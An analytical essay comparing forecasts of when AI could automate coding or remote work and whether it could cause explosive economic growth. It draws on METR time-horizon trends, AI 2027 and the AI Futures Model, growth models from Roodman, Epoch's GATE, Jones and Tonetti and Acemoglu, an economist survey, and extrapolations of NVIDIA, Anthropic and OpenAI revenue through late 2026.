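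These dates are earlier than Cotra's because the forecast needs fewer doublings and each takes less time. In her 2020 forecast, the computing power that a developer could afford in 2025 was about 26 doublings short of the medium-horizon anchor, and each doubling would have taken about eight months. Even a threshold of 100 work-years is only 14 doublings above Opus 4.6's task length. But a doubling of task length and a doubling of compute are different amounts of progress, and the smaller number of doublings supports an earlier date only if the task-length threshold is right.

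METR's original paper proposed a horizon of one work-month as the threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives two reasons for choosing a month. The first is that the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. As of 2025, extrapolating the long-run trend gave 2030 as the date for reaching this threshold, and extrapolating the faster recent trend gave 2027.

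### How AI 2027 used the trend

*Timelines Forecast* (2025), by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, supplied the dates behind AI 2027. Its milestone, the superhuman coder, is more demanding than the Automated Coder. A company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has research engineers, and each would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

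Jurkovic and Lifland both started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, but they disagreed widely about the threshold. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought an AI would have to handle about six months of real work, but he doubted that METR's tasks were a good substitute for it, so he required a much longer horizon on them. His 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years.

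If growth is purely exponential, Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings away and is reached around the end of 2028, while Lifland's is 16 doublings away and is reached in spring 2031. Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds four months to these dates, and companies having better models internally than the public does subtracts about one. Yet the published medians from the method were both 2027. The earlier dates therefore probably come from allowing for AI to speed up AI research and from the 40 to 45 percent chance the forecasters gave to superexponential growth. Both assumptions shorten the later doublings most, which is how Jurkovic and Lifland arrived at the same year even though their thresholds differed by a factor of 80.

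Both forecasters gave overall medians later than 2027 after considering a second method, based on benchmark scores, and influences outside both models. Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. In May 2025 Lifland revised the time-horizon method in response to feedback, moving its median to 2029. The forecasters later disclosed a coding error that had overstated AI's help with research and made a median about nine months too early.

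### Replacing calendar time with effective compute

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its AI Futures Model, whose first stage predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive. The model still uses METR's trend, but treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that spending on chips and the number of AI researchers cannot keep growing at their recent rates for many years, so the time horizon should eventually grow more slowly per year. AI that does research could make it grow faster.

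A forecaster using the model estimates how much effective compute must increase to double the time horizon, and guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. These two numbers determine the effective compute required, and the model simulates when a developer will reach it.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute. If growth slows to tenfold every two years, the same doubling takes eight months. If AI speeds up research enough that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, the doubling takes two months. The trend that METR measures can therefore speed up or slow down in calendar time even if the increase in compute needed for each doubling stays the same.

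The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected less speedup from AI before that point. With Lifland's parameters, its median was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to about 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. He extrapolated the same variable as before, so the choice of variable didn't cause this change.

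By April 2026, both forecasts had moved earlier. Lifland's median went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by about a year and a half, the AI Futures Project reported. Both had assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, that cut alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. A good part of his revision therefore came from a new guess about the threshold, which the new measurements could not determine.

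Evidence about AI's contribution to research has since become stronger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This is evidence against the caution that had made the December model's dates later, but it comes from one company and includes unreleased models. METR's doubling times for public models did not get shorter over the same period.

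### How long a horizon would replace an engineer?

In his interview with AXRP, Lifland says the method's two biggest limitations are having to choose the curve's shape and the threshold. Human performance doesn't supply an obvious threshold, because people have no clear task length at which they stop being competent. A good programmer, for example, can write both short and long programs. METR's human testers had a horizon of only about one hour by its formal definition, but the AI Futures Project attributes this to people giving up on artificial tasks they had little reason to finish.

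METR warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's usual work, because METR's tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time without knowing the project. The tasks also come mainly from three technical fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects the horizons themselves to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly argued in 2025 that the original study gave little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, beyond evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

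Lifland replies that an AI better than people at every task would have no finite time horizon, so he expects the trend to become superexponential at some point, which would make the exact threshold matter less. This argument helps only forecasters who accept that the trend will become superexponential. The AI Futures Project now also relies less on time horizons. In August 2026 it gave the most weight to coding uplift, partly because its members were more confident about how much uplift would amount to replacing the engineers.

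### Are there enough long tasks?

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and notes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. *How to game the METR plot* adds that because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend.

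Cotra, who now works at METR, accepts much of this. She says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. But in January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, and by early March she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, it reached her 80th percentile several months early.

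The noise is also small compared with the growth since 2023. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, and 3.5 months if it is at the top. The shortage of long tasks makes it hard to tell whether the trend sped up in a particular half-year, but it is much less of a problem for estimating roughly how fast horizons have been growing.

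### Does the trend hold for real work?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. It criticizes METR's sample of human testers as small and biased, and its tasks as unrealistic. METR had itself listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work: software can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans at all.

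METR's results support part of this criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

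The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracked how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

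METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons. If every task in a band has the band's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend. But the horizon itself is far lower, since a work week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. Part of that gap may be because OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, while METR's testers start without any background.

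Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the OpenAI data much more pessimistically. He finds that the horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The same rough fit partly supports him, with the 80 percent horizon rising only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. That estimate is fragile because both bands had success rates well below 80 percent. But if it is right, agents are succeeding at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, and a company that wants to dismiss its engineers needs reliable agents.

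Lifland raised his threshold to allow for untidy work. He treated six months of real work as equivalent to ten years on METR's tasks, a factor of 20, which is close to the 18-fold gap in the OpenAI data at 50 percent success. His forecast required 80 percent success, where the gap may be wider. A forecaster could also extrapolate the real-work horizon directly. If it starts at 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it reaches one work-month around May 2029. That is two years later than the four-month trend on METR's tasks reaches the same threshold, but still far earlier than Cotra's 2050. Naam's slower growth at 80 percent success would make the date much later.

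### How close has AI 2027 been?

The AI Futures Project compares the predictions in its scenario, AI 2027, with actual events and estimates how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario. At a pace of 75 percent, events that take nine months in the scenario take 12 months in reality. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at roughly 65 percent. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. In August, it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

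The people who wrote the scenario graded it themselves, and the list of predictions changed between grades. By August the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about compute, so part of the rise may reflect the new list. Progress on uplift to AI research lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The group also acknowledged misses, such as that the Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and that a survey showed no increase in public attention to AI.

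METR's investigation of Anthropic has divided readers further. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the near-doubling of progress to mean that events are several months ahead of AI 2027, while Naam thinks they are falling further behind it each month. thezvi is looking at how fast one company's best models improve, and Naam at how long a task another company's agents can reliably finish. Using a single pace to compare the world with the scenario also assumes that the world will accelerate along with it. In AI 2027, AI speeds up software research by 1.5 times in early 2026 and by much more in 2027, so a world that has moved at 75 percent of the scenario's speed until now could still fall well behind if the feedback from AI research is weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

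## Why do growth models disagree about whether output will take off?

Cotra's transformative AI has to raise growth in the whole world economy about tenfold, not just transform software companies by replacing programmers. Gross world product (GWP) measures this milestone most directly, and the usual threshold is "explosive growth" of more than 30 percent a year. Some forecasters fit a curve to past GWP and extend it. Others use a production function, a formula that turns labour, capital and technology into output, and work out what happens when AI replaces the labour. Some of the resulting models reach explosive growth within a couple of decades, and others never do.

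### Extending the history of world output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and the last is $73.6 trillion. A curve with a constant growth rate fits these figures badly because growth has sped up. According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Roodman found that a power law fits remarkably well. His published figures imply roughly this equation:

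*GWP ≈ $500 trillion × (10 ÷ years left until 2047)^1.8*

It gives $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion in 2046. Each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before, so output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman also built a version with random shocks, to allow for events such as plagues and world wars. Its median date for infinite output was also 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson calculated that the model gives a 50 percent chance of reaching the 30 percent threshold by 2043.

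Roodman thinks the curve shows that the economy is unstable. He doesn't expect infinite output, because he thinks something the model leaves out would eventually matter. When he included natural resources that growth uses up, the model's output took off and then collapsed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly announced that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

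Recent growth is the main evidence against Roodman's date. The growth rate in his equation is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until that date, which comes to 6.4 percent for 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year. The model has also underestimated growth. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives just a 5 percent chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. The 16-year range for his date doesn't allow for the power law being the wrong model.

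In the richest countries, meanwhile, growth has been steady. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. A forecaster who extends that trend, with a little added for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, never reaches 30 percent growth. Both forecasts extrapolate economic output, and they differ because of how far back the forecaster looks and which curve fits that period. Davidson gives recent data more weight for the near future, because it is better, and the long history more weight further out. But he can't tell from either curve whether the last 150 years are a pause or a permanent change, because that depends on why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up.

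### How AI could make growth accelerate again

Standard growth models produce steady growth partly by assumption. In Robert Solow's model, labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model. Only capital responds to output, and it can't sustain growth by itself because each extra machine adds less output when there are no extra workers to run it.

Roodman shows that growth can speed up when people reinvest output in every input. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Reinvestment then doubles each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as if there were now two identical economies. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use a new idea at once. Output is now 4, so four times as much goes back into each input, which rises from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 ×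 6 = 36, and a generation later it is 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

This economy has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if more output also leads to more of each input. Davidson argues that it did until about 1880, because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so the supply of labour no longer rose with output. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, and growth levelled off. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the feedback, because companies could use their output to build more AI workers.

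A rough calculation shows how much technology would have to improve. If a fixed share of output goes into new capital, then:

*growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation*

With 20 percent of output invested, 0.4 units of output per unit of capital and 5 percent depreciation, capital grows by 3 percent a year. When human labour is scarce, adding capital lowers output per unit of capital, and growth slows. If AI does all the work, companies can add AI workers along with machines, so the ratio stays at 0.4 until better technology raises it. Capital growth reaches 30 percent a year once each unit of capital produces 1.75 units of output, about 4.4 times the starting level. Research may get harder over time, which would delay that point, but a growing economy can also pay for more research.

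Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation plausible, because without AI that can replace human workers, the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, identified two possible causes of fast growth besides increasing returns. The AI workforce could expand very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would raise output a lot in a short time. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, slow automation and shortages of land and energy. They found that none of these ruled out explosive growth, but they also thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by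 2100 at roughly 50 percent, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

That condition matters for forecasting a date, because a production function of this kind describes how AI affects growth once AI has arrived. The arrival date has to come from another variable.

### GATE: joining compute to growth

Epoch AI combined the two in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The model runs in a loop:

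1. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute.
2. With more effective compute for training and running AI, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people do now.
3. AI workers, people, capital and natural resources together produce output, and some of it pays for more investment.

An imaginary planner, who knows how all this will turn out, chooses each year's investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

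With its median parameters, GATE reaches artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, in 2034. That date depends on how much effective compute is needed for automation. *GATE* traces this approach to Moravec and Cotra. The forecast is therefore closer in method to Cotra's than to Roodman's, although GWP affects the date by determining how much the planner can invest.

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth takes off well before AI can do every task. Gross world product can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them.

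The default settings also give 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of gross world product, while the largest actual commitments they could point to were around $500 billion. They tried three assumptions that might make the results more realistic, namely that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors see an even chance that AI will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and that workers who lose their jobs to AI never find others. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

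Actual investment in compute is far below what the model's planner chooses, which is a reason to think 2034 is too early. Other simplifications may make the results too cautious. For example, GATE leaves out improvements in technology other than AI and doesn't allow AI software to improve rapidly without much economic growth. Epoch AI says the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and it recommends using GATE to study how the model's parts interact.

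### What happens when half of all tasks become free?

Many economists expect much less acceleration because they think the tasks AI can't do will limit total output. Suppose 100 workers make a product that requires two tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for doing less of the other. With 50 workers on each task, they make 50 units a day. Then AI does the first task for free, in unlimited quantities. All 100 workers move to the second task and make 100 units a day. Output has doubled, but making AI even better at the first task won't raise it further. If the 50 displaced workers can't do the second task, output doesn't rise at all.

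In practice, a company can sometimes do a little more of one task to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if no substitution is possible, as in the example, and at one or above no task is essential. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3, while the default setting in GATE works out at about 0.61. The table shows the factor by which output grows in a simple economy where people do every task at first, then all move to the tasks that have not been automated.

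| Share of tasks that become free | No substitution | Elasticity of 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | Elasticity of about 0.61, as in GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | about 350 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | about 120,000 |

Even with no substitution between tasks, the strictest case, AI that takes over 99 percent of tasks makes the economy a hundred times larger. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to humans shrinks. For output to grow by 30 percent a year, that share has to fall by 23 percent a year with no substitution, 17 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and 10 percent with GATE's elasticity. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the human share fell by only about 1.7 percent a year. To reach 30 percent growth, automation would have to run between 6 and 14 times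 as fast as it has since 1950. The choice of elasticity therefore matters less here than the pace of automation.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

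Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all of software's tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work this way, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18 percent. These gains are smaller than those in the table partly because the calculation keeps everyone else in their current jobs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the same argument using a car, whose speed is limited by the parts that can't withstand 300 miles an hour, even if other parts can.

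Jones and Tonetti then let automation and growth reinforce each other. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They ran this model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have across American business, by 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth is still 2.5 percent in 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

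A single number in the model, which measures the strength of the feedback, explains most of the difference. If it is below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate:

*long-run growth = feedback × population growth ÷ (1 − feedback)*

The business numbers give a feedback of 0.95, so with population growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 19 percent. The economy takes so long to reach that rate that growth looks almost ordinary for the next 75 years. The computer numbers give a feedback of 2.06, and any feedback above one leads to explosive growth.

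The historical estimates behind these results are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. An earlier draft of their paper put the gain in output by 2060 at 19 percent.

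Forecasts can also disagree about dates within the fast case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports, from a talk Jones gave in mid-2026, that growth in his fastest scenario now reaches 13 percent by 2040. It forecasts at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will happen sooner than Jones was willing to imagine. The history of automation can't settle this, since it has never before been possible for machines to take over most cognitive work within a few years.

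### Adding up the savings task by task

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu uses a much simpler calculation. In Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, it rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up across the whole:

*productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks*

Daron Acemoglu's essay *Don't Believe the AI Hype* puts the share of tasks affected by AI at 4.6 percent and the average cost saving at 14.4 percent, based on studies of AI in writing and customer service. Multiplying them gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. His estimate of the GDP gain over the same decade is higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

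Both inputs describe the AI tools that researchers had studied by then, so the estimate could soon be out of date. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different evidence for the inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as large. Even this gain would leave growth in a rich country below 3 percent. The formula can't produce explosive growth with any inputs, because productivity would only double even if every task became free. It works well for small savings over a few years, but it leaves out AI that improves research and an AI workforce that grows along with output, so it is poor evidence against models built around those effects.

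### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Economists may expect modest growth because they doubt that AI will improve much or that very capable AI would change the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these explanations in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year.

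The researchers also asked for forecasts in a "rapid" scenario. In this scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, outperforms every freelance software engineer, and can run robots that help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as a person, although companies may still be slow to adopt it. The median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent.

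If growth averaged 3.5 percent instead of 2 percent for 20 years, output would end up about a third larger. The no-substitution example gives the same gain when a quarter of tasks become free. The scenario describes AI that can do most tasks, so economists must be expecting slow adoption, modest cost savings or persistent weak links. To explain their main forecasts, which do not assume rapid progress, they cited adoption lags, limits on infrastructure and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Their answers to the rapid scenario also varied widely, and the median of 3.5 percent does not show how unsure they were.

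The survey is relevant to the choice of variable because every respondent forecast the same one. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about growth mainly because they had different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes the divide largely to weak links.

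The formal models disagree for similar reasons. In GATE, AI can eventually take over every task, and the planner can invest a quarter of world output in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests a fixed 20 percent of output in capital, and automation follows past rates of improvement. Acemoglu leaves out the feedback. These structural differences determine whether output can take off at all. Parameters matter most in models whose structure allows a takeoff. Changing how fast machines improve turns Jones and Tonetti's 2.5 percent growth in 2075 into infinite income before 2060, while a tenfold change in Acemoglu's inputs adds less than one percentage point a year.

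## Why do revenue and labour-share trends give dates decades apart?

Growth models describe how AI affects output after it arrives, but most take the arrival date from another variable. That variable could be revenue, which rises as customers pay AI to do more work. Two forecasts from 2025 extrapolated AI revenue exponentially, and both reached their thresholds in the early 2030s. Erdil made one of these forecasts but kept his median estimate of about 20 years. Extrapolating the labour share would give a century or more.

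### Erdil's threshold and his three curves

Erdil wanted to know how much revenue AI would earn if it did all remote work, so he estimated what people now earn from remote work. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion. He then lowered this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

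He chose NVIDIA's revenue as his variable because the company publishes its accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI developers. Since early 2023 its annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue multiplied by four) had risen by about $20 billion each quarter. Two years at that rate comes to about $160 billion. The threshold was 125 times that amount, or seven doublings away.

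If NVIDIA's revenue doubles every 13 months, seven doublings take 7.6 years, which matches Erdil's exponential forecast of 7 to 8 years. If revenue instead grows by $80 billion a year, the same increase takes 248 years. Erdil found the exponential forecast too fast and the linear one far too slow. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. He preferred a curve on which the rate falls by about 30 percent per doubling, so that each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before.

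| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Wait for seven doublings, if the first takes 13 months |
|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 16 years |
| 30% (Erdil's curve) | 28 years |

Erdil's curve gives 20 years only if the first doubling takes about nine months. He says the exact size of the slowdown, 30 percent, doesn't matter much because any slowdown would put automation decades away. That claim is too strong, since a 10 percent fall gives a wait of only 11 years. His forecast needs a fairly sharp slowdown, and he himself put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 30 percent.

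### Why two different exponentials agree

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made a similar calculation as a rough check on its main model. It put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and worked out when it would reach $100 trillion, which is about the size of the world economy:

*log($100 trillion ÷ $20 billion) ÷ log(4.1) = log(5,000) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 6 years*

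Extrapolating the AI companies' revenue gives a date around the end of 2031. Erdil's exponential for NVIDIA's revenue, which starts in April 2025, reaches its threshold between spring 2032 and spring 2033. The AI companies' revenue had to grow by a factor 40 times larger than NVIDIA's, because it started at an eighth of NVIDIA's and the project's threshold was five times as high. But that adds only 5.3 doublings, which take 2.6 years at one doubling every six months. The other seven doublings take less than half as long as they do for NVIDIA.

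Some of this agreement is luck, since a series that starts lower needn't grow faster by just enough to make up the difference. The rest comes from exponential growth, which means that an error in the threshold changes the date little. If the AI companies had to reach only $20 trillion, they would get there 14 months sooner. With linear growth, by contrast, raising Erdil's threshold from $20 trillion to $100 trillion would add 1,000 years.

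The AI Futures Project gave revenue some weight but trusted it less than its model of AI capabilities, partly because nobody knows how much revenue would indicate general AI. The right threshold may be far below both of these. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people now earn, customers would pay $2 trillion for it, and NVIDIA's revenue, extrapolated exponentially, would reach that 3.6 years earlier. Competition is already pushing prices down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

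### Why the labour share barely moves

Erdil mentions the labour share only in passing and gives no arithmetic for it, but his other figures allow a rough calculation. If AI took over all remote work and its owners received the wages instead, labour's share of American GDP would fall from 60 percent to about 32 percent. That would take a century if the share fell by 0.28 percentage points a year.

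The labour share can barely change while automation advances. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines now do most tasks. Workers still receive about 60 percent of American income because people moved to work that machines couldn't do. In the two-task example, once AI does the first task for free, everything customers pay goes to the people who do the second, so labour's share is 100 percent. It collapses only when AI can do the second task too.

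Extrapolating the labour share is a poor way to date the automation of remote work, because the share may change little before AI takes over the last tasks. Extrapolating revenue can instead give too early a date, because revenue can rise steeply while AI is only helping people do their jobs. Erdil used the century-long forecast to show how much depends on the choice of trend, and didn't endorse it.

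### NVIDIA's results since the forecast

NVIDIA's revenue soon stopped growing linearly. The company reported $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026 and $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. The table compares the last figure, annualised to $463 billion, with the three curves, which each start from $160 billion in early 2025.

| Curve | Annualised revenue in October 2026 |
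|---|---|
| Linear, adding $20 billion a quarter | $300 billion |
| Erdil's slowing curve, with a first doubling of 13 months | About $430 billion |
| Exponential, doubling every 13 months | About $490 billion |
| Actual result | $463 billion |

Over the past year, NVIDIA's annualised revenue grew by an average of $59 billion each quarter, almost three times as much as the linear rule predicts. In the latest quarter it grew by $78 billion. A straight line fitted to the past year would reach $20 trillion in 83 years instead of 248.

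The actual result lies about halfway between the slowing curve and the exponential, so it doesn't rule out either. But the latest year looks more like the exponential. Revenue grew by 103 percent, doubling in just under 12 months, whereas on the slowing curve the second doubling should take about 19 months. One of Erdil's reasons for expecting a slowdown, the linear trend, no longer applies.

### What the AI companies now earn

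Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. The annual figures in such filings are audited, but quarterly ones normally aren't. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing, so its figures come from leaks and press reports.

| Company and period | Revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing |
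| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Leaked copy of an audited statement |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source, unaudited |

Anthropic's annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and its quarterly figures come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from a leaked statement that the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The $10 billion figure for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from one anonymous Bloomberg source, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

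The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). This difference matters when comparing the companies' sizes but has little effect on an exponential forecast. If Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by a constant 25 percent, correcting for it would delay the forecast date by about a third of a doubling time, which is less than two months at the past year's pace.

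Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion annualised. That is about five and a half times the figure a year earlier, compared with the 4.1-fold annual growth that the AI Futures Project assumed. If revenue grew at the project's rate from this higher level, it would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031, half a year earlier than before. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would treat growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines and twofold or less as evidence for longer ones, so by his test growth so far favours shorter timelines.

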